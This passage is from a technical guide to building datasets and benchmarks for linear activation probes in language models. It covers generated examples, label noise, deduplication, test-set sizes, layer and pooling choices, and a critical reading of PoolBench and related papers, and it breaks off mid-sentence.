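A language model can write positive and negative examples for any concept that a prompt can describe. The dataset's builder can also use the prompt to control and vary other properties of the texts. The generated dataset in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) covers four languages, four tones, four formats and lengths from about 20 to 200 words. The dataset records these properties for each text, so the experimenters could train a probe on one variant, such as short texts, and test it on another. None of the four properties had a significant effect on accuracy.

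The main risk is that the generator's writing habits distinguish one class from the other. This is most likely when people write one class and a model writes the other. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (*Judging by the Cover*, 2026) examined MedHallu, a medical benchmark that pairs a reference conclusion with a false answer written by a model. A classifier that used only six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negations, separated the false answers from the reference conclusions with an AUROC of 0.821. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.710.

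The same model should therefore write both classes, though its style may still differ between the two prompts. For example, a model asked to make ambition obvious may use the same few phrases each time. Using several models reduces the influence of any one style, though less so if they all repeat the same phrases. For this reason, the dataset in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (2026) contains responses from three models.

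Generated texts can also imitate real ones poorly. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies harmful to a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each concept had four to six test sets, each with its own kind of conversation. Probes trained on real conversations of the same kind as a test set reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on it. Probes trained on conversations that a model wrote to fit the same description levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96 as more of them were added.

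### The Toronto method

Abdelwahab and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, combined templates with generation. Their method has six steps:

1. They split English books from Project Gutenberg, a free library of e-books, into sentences, and took one to three consecutive sentences at random as a template. GPT-4o discarded templates that were incoherent or not about people. The remaining 30,000 can serve for any concept that concerns people.
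2. They drafted a definition of the concept and had a model write examples without seeing it. Each researcher labelled these independently, using the draft and their own intuition. If the labels relied on a feature missing from the draft, they added it. After two or three rounds, the definition of ambition was a character's desire to achieve a goal, result or higher status through effort, skill or courage.
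3. One instance of GPT-4o wrote the positives and another wrote the negatives. Both had to follow the template's order of subjects and verbs but change its meaning. The negative prompt ruled out the opposite of the concept as well, so a sentence about laziness would not qualify.
4. After every five examples, the prompt moved to a new setting. There were eleven, including the workplace, sports, politics and social media.
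5. GPT-4o, now prompted as a classifier, relabelled every text according to the definition. The researchers revised this prompt until its accuracy exceeded 90 per cent on at least 360 texts that they had labelled by hand.
6. They kept a pair only if the classifier gave its two texts opposite labels. They also removed pairs that named the concept, which for ambition meant any word with the stem "ambit" or "aspir".

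The resulting dataset is balanced, and the two texts in each pair come from the same generator and have similar sentence structure. Abdelwahab and colleagues read several samples to check that the structures matched, but did not check this systematically.

In the ambition pair quoted earlier, Jake aims for a million followers and Sarah needs her followers to see something. Both sentences are confident remarks about social media. Besides the names and the number, they differ in that Jake's has a deadline and the verb "aim", which nearly names the concept but passes the word filter. Words like this may explain why a probe reached 87 per cent on averaged token embeddings.

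The events differ too, because each generator writes its sentence without access to the other's. In the five other ambition pairs that the paper prints, two of the positive sentences are about startups and two of the negative ones are about photo albums. Five pairs are too few to establish a pattern across thousands of pairs, but a dataset builder can look for one by comparing how often each word appears in the two classes. Researchers use the word "confound" for any property besides the concept, such as topic, that differs between the classes.

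The team built datasets for four concepts in this way. The probe accuracies are for Llama-3-8B:

| Concept | Texts | Hand-labelled texts used to test the classifier | Classifier accuracy | Probe accuracy, layer 15 | Probe accuracy, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 360 | 98% | 91% | 92% |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 500 | 92% | 90% | 92% |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 600 | 92% | 96% | 95% |
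| Envy | 15,350 | 471 | 93% | 95% | 94% |

Probes with only 80 weights kept most of this accuracy.

### When annotators disagree

The classifier accuracies in this table are not directly comparable. For ambition and envy, four people labelled each text, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.75 for both concepts. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce, and 1 means full agreement. If both labels are equally common, a kappa of 0.75 means that two annotators agree on 87.5 per cent of texts.

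Before testing the classifier, the team dropped the texts whose labels were uncertain, 37 of 397 for ambition and 29 of 500 for envy. The 98 per cent accuracy for ambition therefore applies only to the clearer cases. If the classifier had been right on half of the dropped texts, its accuracy on all 397 would have been about 94 per cent. The generated datasets did not go through this filter, so they probably contain similar borderline texts. For investigation and democracy, a single annotator labelled every text, so disagreement between annotators could not be measured. The annotators were students, and the team acknowledges that some examples were quite subjective.

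Borderline texts are useful if the builder keeps them separate from the clear examples. Northeastern's guide recommends writing down ten clear positives, ten clear negatives and five borderline texts along with the definition. If annotators disagree about a text, a probe score near the boundary is reasonable, and counting it as an error makes the concept look less separable than it is.

The Toronto method also uses one model, GPT-4o, to write the texts and to label them, so errors about the concept in the writing may be repeated in the labelling. Checkervarty used a stricter procedure for instruction-following, in which two judge models from different companies, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, both had to assign the intended label to each text in a pair. Checkervarty also verified 30 to 40 per cent of the samples for the instruction and harm concepts by hand.

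### What label errors do to the score

The effect of label errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) lists three types from the literature on noisy labels: errors equally likely for every text, errors more common in one class, and errors that depend on the text's content.

If the errors within each class have nothing to do with the probe's score, their effect on a test set is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the share of texts labelled positive that are really negative, and *b* the share of texts labelled negative that are really positive. Then

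measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Random errors in the test labels make a concept look less separable. If 5 per cent of the labels in each class are wrong, a perfect probe scores an AUROC of 0.95, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.77.

Accuracy has a similar ceiling, which makes the democracy result in the table above puzzling. If 8 per cent of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect probe would match only about 92 per cent of them, but the probe at layer 15 matched 96 per cent. Keeping only pairs with opposite labels may have removed most of the errors, or the classifier's mistakes may follow a pattern that the probe learned to repeat. Labelling a sample of the final test set by hand would show which explanation is right.

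Errors in the training labels have a different effect. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted datasets for six behaviours, such as power-seeking, and measured how well the resulting difference of means steered a model. Each dataset had 1,000 pairs, 800 of them used for training. In one experiment they swapped the labels in some of the pairs, and steering changed little until the swapped share exceeded about 20 per cent.

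The arithmetic of the difference of means explains this. If a share *e* of the pairs has swapped labels, the new positive average is 1 − *e* parts positive and *e* parts negative, and the new negative average is the reverse. The difference between them is, on average, 1 − 2*e* times the original. Swapping 20 per cent of the pairs therefore shortens the vector to 60 per cent of its length but hardly changes its direction, as Anderson and colleagues observed in the activations. An AUROC computed along the vector depends only on its direction, so random swaps in training should lower the score only slightly, although Anderson and colleagues tested steering, not probe scores.

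Systematic errors are more harmful. When Anderson and colleagues replaced part of a dataset with pairs for a different behaviour, the vector turned towards that behaviour. Increasing the training data to 8,068 examples made no meaningful difference. A more robust way of computing the averages often helped, but it was less reliable when the two behaviours were similar. A benchmark could have the same problem if its classifier counted every competitive remark as ambition. The concept direction would then lean towards competitiveness, and the score would not reveal the mistake because the test labels would contain it too.

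### Removing duplicates and dividing the texts

Language models repeat themselves, and public corpora often contain the same passage more than once. If copies of a text end up in both the training set and the test set, the probe can score well by remembering them. Agarwal searched for duplicates by computing each passage's MD5 hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts. Changing a single comma produces a different code, so this method misses near-duplicates. Checkervarty looked for near-duplicates as well when comparing the generated conversations with the evaluation data, and found none. The builder should remove duplicates before dividing the data, so that copies can't end up in both sets.

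Both texts of a matched pair should go in the training set or both in the test set, because a test text whose near-copy appeared in training with the opposite label can distort the score. Namjoo and colleagues followed this rule in cross-validation, which divides the data into several parts and tests on each in turn. Checkervarty split conversations by the user's first message, which keeps replies to the same request together. Abdelwahab and colleagues report the proportions of their split but do not say whether they kept pairs together. The same rule applies to texts that share anything else, such as a template, a source document or an author.

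### How many texts to collect

A test set has to be large enough to distinguish a weak result from luck. If a probe has learned nothing, its true AUROC is 0.5, but the measured value varies from one sample of texts to the next. With *n*₁ positives and *n*₀ negatives, the standard error of this variation is

√[(*n*₁ + *n*₀ + 1) / (12 *n*₁ *n*₀)]

For equal classes of *n* texts this is close to 1/√(6*n*), so halving the error takes four times as many texts. About 95 per cent of results from a useless probe fall within 1.96 standard errors of 0.5:

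| Test texts per class | Standard error at chance | 95% range for a useless probe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 140 | 0.035 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 300 | 0.024 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 700 | 0.015 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

The builder chooses the test set's size based on the smallest AUROC worth detecting. For an 80 per cent probability of detecting a true AUROC of 0.55 at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the 0.05 difference from chance must be about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error can then be at most 0.018, which requires about 520 test texts per class. The Toronto ambition test set has more than twice that many, with roughly 1,185 per class.

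The margin of error should be calculated from the number of texts used for each score. Agarwal divided 700 training passages per class into five parts of about 140 for cross-validation, and reports a 95 per cent margin of ±0.0276 for each part. The formula above gives a margin of ±0.068 at chance for 140 texts per class. The published margin is closer to what the formula gives for all 700.

The formula also assumes independent texts. A hundred sentences from one template contain less information than a hundred unrelated sentences. For such data, it's better to estimate the error by repeatedly drawing whole templates or pairs at random and recomputing the AUROC.

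The number of training texts a probe needs depends on the concept. Northeastern's guide recommends 2,000 to 5,000 for a linear probe, with a minimum of 500, but Checkervarty needed far fewer for some concepts. Checkervarty trained probes on Gemma-3-27B with 10 to 590 generated conversations. With 80 conversations, the probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies were already within a few hundredths of their final AUROC. For instruction-following, training on 80 conversations instead of 590 lowered AUROC by up to 0.21.

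Checkervarty attributes most of this gap to differences in how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation works on other kinds. For all three concepts, training on 7 to 11 generated conversations of a single kind was typically enough to achieve half of the possible improvement on that kind. But a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation scored 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction-following. A probe trained on unjustified refusals, for example, may still miss a reply that contradicts the document it was supposed to use.

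A builder can run the same test on a small generated set by listing the kinds of text the concept covers, training on one kind and testing on the others. Checkervarty suggests multiplying the number of texts needed for one kind by 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*), where *K* is the number of kinds and *T* is the AUROC on the other kinds. For instruction-following, with six kinds and a *T* of 0.80, the rule gives a multiplier of 3, but the measured multiplier was about 5. Checkervarty claims the rule is accurate only to within a factor of two or three.

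## Choosing the layer and pooling the tokens

The builder must reduce each text to a single vector. A 400-token passage produces 13,200 vectors in Llama-3-8B, or 33 per token. Choosing a layer leaves 400, and pooling combines them into one. Trying many combinations of layer and pooling method takes little effort, so the builder can easily report one that scored best by chance.

### Choosing a layer without the test data

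If a probe has learned nothing and the test set has 140 texts per class, the AUROC at any one layer varies around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.035. If the builder scores 32 layers on the test set and reports the best, the expected result is about 0.57. Trying four pooling rules at each layer raises it to about 0.59. These figures assume independent errors. The real inflation is smaller because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers give similar scores.

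To avoid this problem, the builder needs a third set of texts for validation. The builder trains a probe at every layer on the training set, compares the layers on the validation set, and scores only the chosen layer on the test set. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) chose a layer for each concept this way in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*. If there are too few texts for three sets, the builder can use cross-validation, as long as they choose the layer afresh within each training part. Publishing every layer's validation score also lets readers see whether the chosen layer is an isolated peak.

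For PoolBench, Agarwal compared three candidate layers per model and kept the one where plain averaging of the tokens gave the highest mean AUROC over all 17 concepts. This was layer 31 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 16 in Mistral-7B. The candidates for Llama were layers 16, 24 and 31, so no layer in the first half of that model was tested. Agarwal chose the layer using the same training passages as the published scores, and used the 300 test passages per class only for auxiliary checks. Reusing the training passages probably raised the scores very little, because there were only three candidates and the choice depended on an average over many concepts.

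Agarwal also reports that the results hardly depend on the layer, with rank correlations of 0.961 to 0.990 between candidate layers. But these correlations are computed over every combination of concept and pooling rule, and results differ far more between concepts than between most of the rules, so the correlations would be high even if the order of the best pooling rules changed from layer to layer.

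A single layer for all concepts makes the concepts easier to compare, but it may suit some better than others. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trained probes at every layer of two small models. For each concept they located the "belief point", the layer at which the average probe score of the positives rises most in a single step:

| Model | Truthfulness | Toxicity |
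|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Layer 1 | Layer 14 |

In Gemma-2-2B, scores for a third concept, reasoning, fell below their starting value between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15. A builder who probed only layer 10 could conclude that the model represents reasoning poorly.

The belief point is a poor substitute for comparing AUROC on validation texts. It uses only the positives, so it could mark a layer where the negatives' scores rise just as much. It also depends on the length of the activation vectors, which tends to grow as layers add to them. The belief point for truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B is especially doubtful, because the average score there is only 0.11, compared with 0.43 at the belief point for toxicity.

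For some datasets, the layer makes little difference. The accuracy of the Toronto probes differed by at most two percentage points between layers 15 and 32 of Llama-3-8B.

### What each pooling rule keeps

| Pooling rule | Result | What it keeps | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | The final token's vector | Information that attention has brought to the end of the text | Anything irrelevant to predicting the next token |
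| Mean | The average of all the tokens' vectors | Signals spread through the text | A strong signal in a few tokens |
| Window | The average of the last 4, 8 or 16 tokens | The end of the text, with less noise than one token | Signals from earlier in the text |
| Maximum per dimension | The highest value in each dimension | Extreme values | Which values occurred together |
| Maximum token score | The highest probe score of any token | A single clear occurrence | How much of the text shows the concept |

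With a linear probe, the score of an average vector equals the average of the token scores. Suppose that token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that 4 of the 400 tokens in each positive text score 5 points higher than they otherwise would. Averaging over each text leaves a difference of 0.05 between the classes, which is also the standard deviation of the text averages, so the AUROC is only 0.76. Using the highest token score instead separates the classes almost perfectly, because it is about 6 in a positive text and 3 in a negative one.

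The result reverses if the concept raises every token's score slightly. With a rise of 0.2 for all 400 tokens, the average gives an AUROC of 0.998 and the maximum gives about 0.65. Real token scores are not independent, but the calculation suggests using the average for a property of the whole text, such as an academic tone, and the maximum for something that may occur in a single phrase.

The two kinds of maximum can also give different scores. Suppose a text has two tokens with vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3), and a probe subtracts the second number from the first. The tokens score 3 and −3, so the maximum token score is 3. Taking the maximum in each dimension gives (3, 3), which scores 0 and is neither token's vector.

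Averaging can also reveal a text's length if it includes the marker that many models place at the start. In the models discussed here, a token's vector depends only on that token and those before it, so the marker has the same vector in every text. That vector has a weight of 1/400 in an average over 400 tokens and 1/100 in an average over 100. A probe can use this difference if the classes differ in length. Leaving the marker out removes this particular clue.

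### The PoolBench comparison

Agarwal designed PoolBench to compare pooling rules while keeping everything else fixed. It applies 19 rules to the same 37,693 passages in three models. The rules include averages that give some tokens more weight and averages restricted to certain parts of speech. The table shows the AUROC of twelve rules, averaged over the 17 concepts:

| Pooling rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Mean |
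|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four chunk averages | 0.7802 | 0.7836 | 0.7758 | 0.7799 |
| Average weighted by attention | 0.7747 | 0.7650 | 0.7710 | 0.7702 |
| Plain average | 0.7673 | 0.7751 | 0.7676 | 0.7700 |
| Average of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 0.7661 | 0.7731 | 0.7660 | 0.7684 |
| Last 16 tokens | 0.7688 | 0.7752 | 0.7538 | 0.7659 |
| Random token | 0.7661 | 0.7718 | 0.7568 | 0.7649 |
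| Last token | 0.7768 | 0.7642 | 0.7509 | 0.7640 |
| Last 4 tokens | 0.7685 | 0.7690 | 0.7417 | 0.7597 |
| Maximum per dimension | 0.7506 | 0.7527 | 0.7393 | 0.7475 |
| First token, labelled "CLS" | 0.6624 | 0.6669 | 0.6605 | 0.6633 |
| Average weighted towards rare words | 0.5921 | 0.6118 | 0.6132 | 0.6057 |
| First token | 0.5003 | 0.4981 | 0.5071 | 0.5018 |

Agarwal concludes that the four-chunk rule is the best general choice and that the last token, a common default, is significantly worse, with a mean AUROC 0.0159 lower. Plain averaging falls between the two, 0.0060 above the last token.

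Under the significance test, two rules differ if their average ranks over the concepts and models are more than 8.069 places apart. The four-chunk rule has an average rank of 4.70, plain averaging 6.97 and the last token 13.12. The four-chunk rule is therefore significantly better than the last token, but plain averaging does not differ significantly from either. Agarwal counts 77 significantly different pairs of rules out of 171, but only 15 pairs in the published list of ranks are far enough apart. The list covers all 17 concepts and the test only 11, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

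The last token ranks low, but its mean is respectable because it does very well on one concept. On conditionality in Gemma, it scores 0.7532, while plain averaging scores 0.4208. Without that concept, plain averaging's lead over the last token in Gemma would grow from 0.011 to 0.032. The conditionality result also contradicts Agarwal's statement that the four-chunk rule beats the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 on every concept of medium difficulty. Conditionality is in that group, and the four-chunk rule scores only 0.5337 on it in Gemma.

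The average weighted towards rare words may score low because the method also removes the direction along which the passage vectors vary most. If two classes differ strongly, that could be the concept direction itself. Agarwal attributes the low score to the reduced weight of common words. In Llama, the method does badly on several concepts that other rules separate almost perfectly, such as academic tone, where it scores 0.5152, but it reaches 0.9042 on toxicity.

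### Checking the ranking against the definitions

The winning rule should be almost the same as plain averaging. Agarwal defines it as splitting the passage into four chunks, averaging each chunk, and then averaging the four results. In a passage of 400 tokens, each chunk has 100 tokens, so every token has a weight of 1/4 × 1/100 = 1/400, as in a plain average.

With 401 tokens, the definition rounds the chunk length up to 101, which leaves 98 tokens for the last chunk. Tokens in the first three chunks then have a weight of 1/404 and those in the last chunk 1/392, compared with 1/401 in a plain average. The two pooled vectors differ by

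four-chunk average − plain average = 0.0056 × (average of the last 98 tokens − average of the first 303)

For passages of 300 to 500 tokens, the factor in front is at most 0.0075. Such a small shift towards the end of the passage is very unlikely to raise the mean AUROC by 0.0099.

The results for conditionality make this explanation even less likely. Its passages all have 300 to 500 tokens, yet the four-chunk rule scores 0.1129 higher than plain averaging in Gemma. That one concept supplies about 78 per cent of the rule's overall lead over plain averaging in Gemma, and about 35 per cent in Llama. The windows suggest where the difference might come from:

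| Pooling rule | AUROC for conditionality in Gemma |
|---|---|
| Last 4 tokens | 0.8110 |
| Last 8 tokens | 0.7840 |
| Last 16 tokens | 0.7139 |
| Average of four chunk averages | 0.5337 |
| Plain average | 0.4208 |

The more weight a rule gives to the end of the passage, the higher it scores. The four-chunk rule's rank would fit this pattern if the code gave the end more weight than the rule's definition does.

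Very short texts are an exception to the near-equality. A 17-token text, for example, divides into chunks of 5, 5, 5 and 2. PoolBench has short texts for toxicity and deference. On deference in Gemma, the four-chunk rule scored 0.8817, below plain averaging at 0.8990, so uneven chunks don't explain the rule's lead either.

The scores of the two first-token rules also conflict with their definitions. Agarwal defines both as the vector of the first token, so they should have the same score. One averages 0.5018, as expected if that token is the start marker, whose vector is the same in every passage. The other, labelled "CLS" after a marker used by the older model BERT, scores 0.6633, so it must use something else. If it uses the first ordinary token, its score reflects only how the passages begin.

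The random-token rule is suspicious for the opposite reason. A single token chosen from several hundred should be a much noisier summary than their average, but its mean AUROC is only 0.0051 lower. In Goldberg and colleagues' experiments, a random token did clearly worse than an average on images and somewhat worse on text. Agarwal's code may have averaged many random tokens instead of using one. Two other rules, one weighting tokens by attention and one selecting attention heads, have the same scores in Gemma to four decimal places. Agarwal acknowledges a similar fault in a rule based on grammatical relations, which always fell back to plain averaging because the parser found no relations.

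Agarwal gives public URLs for the evaluation code and the extracted activations. Recomputing the four-chunk average from those activations would show whether its lead is real. Until then, plain averaging is the safer default because it is easy to reproduce and its AUROC varies by less than 0.008 across the three models.

### How much the construction of the direction matters

Agarwal also compared four ways of building the concept direction, averaging over all the concepts and pooling rules:

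| Method | Direction | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Average positive minus average negative | 0.7373 |
| Logistic regression | Weights of a trained linear probe | 0.7313 |
| Principal component analysis | The direction in which the differences between positives and negatives vary most | 0.7057 |
| Representation engineering | Agarwal's version of a method by Zou and colleagues | 0.5908 |

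Agarwal infers that construction matters more than pooling because the gap between the best and worst construction methods, 0.1465, is about nine times the gap between the four-chunk rule and the last token. But those are two reasonable pooling rules, and the best and worst pooling rules are 0.2781 apart. Between common defaults, the two choices matter equally, since the difference of means leads logistic regression by 0.0060 and plain averaging leads the last token by the same amount.

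Representation engineering's low score on PoolBench applies only to the implementation tested, and the original method may do better. Agarwal describes the method once as normalising the differences between pairs and once as an iterative search for a "refusal direction", so it is unclear which version produced the score. The implementation also failed to yield a valid direction more often than the other methods did.

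Agarwal says that a logistic probe produced the pooling scores, but the average of all 19 is 0.7373, which is the figure for the difference of means. The figure for logistic regression is 0.7313. The main ranking therefore probably shows how well texts separate along the difference of means, and a trained probe might rank the pooling rules differently.

### When a few tokens contain the signal

Goldberg and colleagues studied how a concept's signal is distributed within a text or image. They used datasets whose labels mark the tokens that show the concept, and scored each token by its dot product with a concept direction. Many tokens inside a passage labelled as joyful scored no higher than tokens from texts without joy. In a set of images, they measured the share of tokens labelled with a concept that scored above 98 per cent of the tokens from images without it. This share grew with depth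 and levelled off in the middle layers, but averaged only about 40 per cent at its peak.

They then classified whole texts by the highest token score. They chose the layer and the threshold on validation data and compared the F1 scores with those of other pooling rules. For Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, the results on three text datasets were:

| Dataset | Random token | Last token | Mean | Highest token score |
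|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Using the highest token score worked best on every dataset, while using the last token worked about as well as using a random one. The researchers also varied the threshold to test how concentrated the signal was. Detection was usually best when only the top 5 to 10 per cent of the tokens labelled with the concept exceeded the threshold. When it was lower, too many tokens from texts without the concept exceeded it too.

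These results are compatible with PoolBench, where the maximum did worse than the average. PoolBench takes the maximum in each dimension, so the pooled vector can combine values from hundreds of tokens. Its concepts also include styles that run through a whole passage, whereas Goldberg and colleagues mostly looked for concepts confined to part of a text or image.

They explain the concentration by the way attention updates the token scores. Consider an idealised attention head that both reads and writes along the concept direction. If *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, then

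new *s*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ + λ × (weighted average of all token scores)

The weight of token *j* in this average is proportional to exp(γ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ), where λ and γ are positive constants. A token with a high score attends mostly to other tokens with high scores, so its own score rises further. For example, if one of 100 tokens has a score of 2, another has a score of 1 and the rest have 0, then with λ = 0.5 and γ = 1 the scores after one step are about 2.36, 1.08 and 0.02. The gap between the top two tokens has grown by 28 per cent, compared with only 7 per cent for the gap between the second and the rest.

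Goldberg and colleagues prove that the gaps between high scores grow faster whenever the attention-weighted scores are skewed towards high values. After enough layers, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among high scores shrink again. Real layers contain many heads and other components, so the proof does not establish how strong the effect is in practice, but removing heads of this kind narrowed the gap between the highest scores and the rest more than removing random heads did.

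A low score from averaged activations doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. If the concept can appear in a single sentence of a long passage, the benchmark's builder should also report the highest score of any single token. Longer texts have more chances to produce a high score by accident, so the texts in the two classes should be of similar length.

### Placing the text inside a prompt

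The last token is more useful if the text ends where the model has to use the concept to predict the next token. The MAXBENCH sentences stop just before the name of an animal or country for this reason. A prompt wrapper can do the same for any text by adding a question about the concept.

Experimenters used such a wrapper with the Utility dataset, whose sentence pairs describe more and less pleasant situations. One pair contrasts forgetting a protective mask on a visit to a nursing home with forgetting it on a visit to a pet store. The experimenters instructed Llama-2-7b-chat to consider the amount of happiness in the scenario, then gave the sentence, and ended the prompt with the unfinished statement "The amount of happiness in the scenario is". They considered this wrapper crucial for good separability.

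With the wrapper, a linear classifier identified the more pleasant sentence in about 83 per cent of the test pairs. Subtracting the activation for the wrapped word "Hate" from that for "Love" gave a direction that reached about 78 per cent without any training data. The experimenters did not report the accuracy without the wrapper, so the size of the wrapper's effect is unknown.

Words added before the text can influence the vectors of all its tokens, while words added after it create new positions where the model can combine what came before. Ponde and colleagues found no improvement when they put an instruction before each tweet, but they averaged the activations instead of reading them at a position where the model had to answer. When averaging, the builder should use only the tokens of the original text, because the added tokens dilute the signal.

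With a wrapper, the benchmark tests whether the activations distinguish the concept after the model has been asked about it, rather than while the model reads ordinary text. This result is relevant to a monitor that can rerun each text through the model with the same question, but it may overstate the performance of a monitor that reads activations during normal use. Scoring the same texts without a wrapper, and with a wrapper that asks about an unrelated property, would show how much of the separation depends on naming the concept.

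## Choosing a probe and a separability score

After pooling, each text is one vector. The builder still has to choose a probe, which turns each vector into a score, and a measure of how well these scores separate the classes. On PoolBench, the mean AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 when only the concept direction changed.

### Linear probes

A linear probe scores an activation *h* as *w*·*h* + *b*. The offset *b* only moves the cut between the classes, so linear probes differ mainly in how they choose the direction *w*. The difference of means uses

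*w* = *m*₊ − *m*₋

where *m*₊ and *m*₋ are the average activations of the positives and the negatives. This direction ignores how much the activations vary within each class.

Fisher's linear discriminant takes this variation into account:

*w* = *S*⁻¹(*m*₊ − *m*₋)

*S* is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies within a class and how the dimensions vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to noisy dimensions. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no direction separates them better than the resulting one. *S* is hard to estimate because it has about 8.4 million distinct entries for vectors of 4,096 numbers. With fewer texts than dimensions, *S* has no inverse, so researchers usually add a small constant to its diagonal.

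Logistic regression learns *w* and *b* from labelled texts. It converts each score into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)) and minimises

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + λ‖*w*‖²

where *y* is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. The sum is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label, and the last term penalises large weights. The size of λ determines which of the other probes the result resembles. If λ is very large and the classes are balanced, every probability stays close to 0.5 and *w* points along the difference of means. If λ is tiny, the classes are normal with equal covariance and there are many more texts than dimensions, *w* approaches Fisher's direction.

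With matched pairs, the builder can also subtract each negative from its positive and compute the first principal component of the differences Δ, which is the unit vector *w* that maximises Σ(*w*·Δ)². Standard software first subtracts the average difference from every Δ, which removes the difference of means and leaves only the variation between pairs. A principal component has no fixed sign, so *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) sets the sign at each layer by a majority rule over labelled examples. The paper cites earlier work in which the difference of means often recovered directions better than principal components did.

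A small example shows how far these probes can diverge. Suppose activations have only two dimensions, the negatives average (0, 0) and the positives average (2, 2). Within each class, the dimensions vary independently and normally, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 3 in the second. With unlimited texts, the probes would give:

| Probe | Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's discriminant, or logistic regression with almost no penalty | (1, 0.11) | 0.93 |
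| First dimension alone | (1, 0) | 0.92 |
| Difference of means | (1, 1) | 0.81 |
| First principal component of pair differences | (0.24, 1) | 0.72 |
| The same, after subtracting the average difference | (0, 1) | 0.68 |

The principal component does badly because it follows the noisy second dimension. The example assumes that the two texts in a pair vary independently. Closely matched pairs share much of their variation, and subtraction cancels the shared part, which brings the component closer to the difference of means.

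*Fresh in memory* (2025) gives a real example of principal components missing a signal. The experimenters fine-tuned a language model in two stages, and a linear probe could distinguish activations for data from the two stages, but the two groups overlapped completely along the two largest principal components. These were components of all the activations rather than of pair differences, but in both cases a principal component follows the largest variation, whether or not that variation is related to the labels.

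### When the directions disagree

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that the difference of means and Fisher's discriminant point in the same direction only if multiplying the difference of means by *S* leaves its direction unchanged. This holds, for example, when all dimensions are equally noisy and uncorrelated. The paper also proves that the cosine between the two directions is at least 1/κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest variance in any direction to the smallest. In the example above, κ is 9, so the bound is 0.11, while the actual cosine is 0.78. If the variances differ by a factor of thousands, the bound is too close to 0 to be useful.

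Directions also differ from sample to sample. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured this with 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages per language, covering 25 topics. They repeatedly divided 15 of the topics into two groups, computed a difference-of-means direction from each, and averaged the cosine between the two. For the last token in four models, this split-half agreement was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. In the model with the lowest agreement, a logistic probe still classified 62.5 per cent of the Yoruba messages correctly. A probe can therefore beat chance at a layer where a new sample of texts would give a very different concept direction.

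Said and colleagues also compared the difference of means with the weights of logistic probes. The difference of means had higher split-half agreement in all 23 combinations of model, language and pooling rule that they could test, which is a good reason to prefer it when the direction itself matters, as in steering. The comparison may favor the difference of means somewhat, because they tried only one penalty for the logistic probes and chose each layer by how stable the difference of means was on the other ten topics.

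Low agreement may simply result from having too few texts. If new topics vary in the same way as the old ones, using *k* times as many topics raises an agreement of *r* to *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so raising agreement from 0.10 to 0.90 would take about 80 times as many topics.

High agreement also doesn't prove that the direction represents the concept. With averaged Yoruba activations at layer 2 of one model, agreement was 0.94 on the ten topics used to choose the layer, but the direction had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with one that separates long messages from short ones.

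### Probes on a few dimensions

A sparse probe uses only the dimensions that separate the classes best on the training texts. One can rank the dimensions by their individual AUROC, keep the top *k* and train a logistic probe on those. In the two-dimensional example, the first dimension alone separates the classes almost as well as Fisher's discriminant. The SAE probes of Kantamneni and colleagues are also sparse.

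The method fails when a concept is spread thinly over many dimensions. Suppose each of 4,096 independent dimensions separates the class means by only 0.05 standard deviations. The best single dimension has an AUROC of 0.51, and 80 dimensions together reach 0.62, but a probe on all of them reaches 0.99. A sparse probe's low score may therefore reflect how the model distributes the concept, so the builder should report a full linear probe beside it.

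### A nonlinear probe for comparison

Some classes have no flat boundary between them, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday versus the other days when the week is arranged in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) mentions another possibility from experiments by Csordás and colleagues (2024), whose networks represented different classes as inner and outer shells along an axis, like the layers of an onion.

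A small neural network with one hidden layer can learn such boundaries. Its score is

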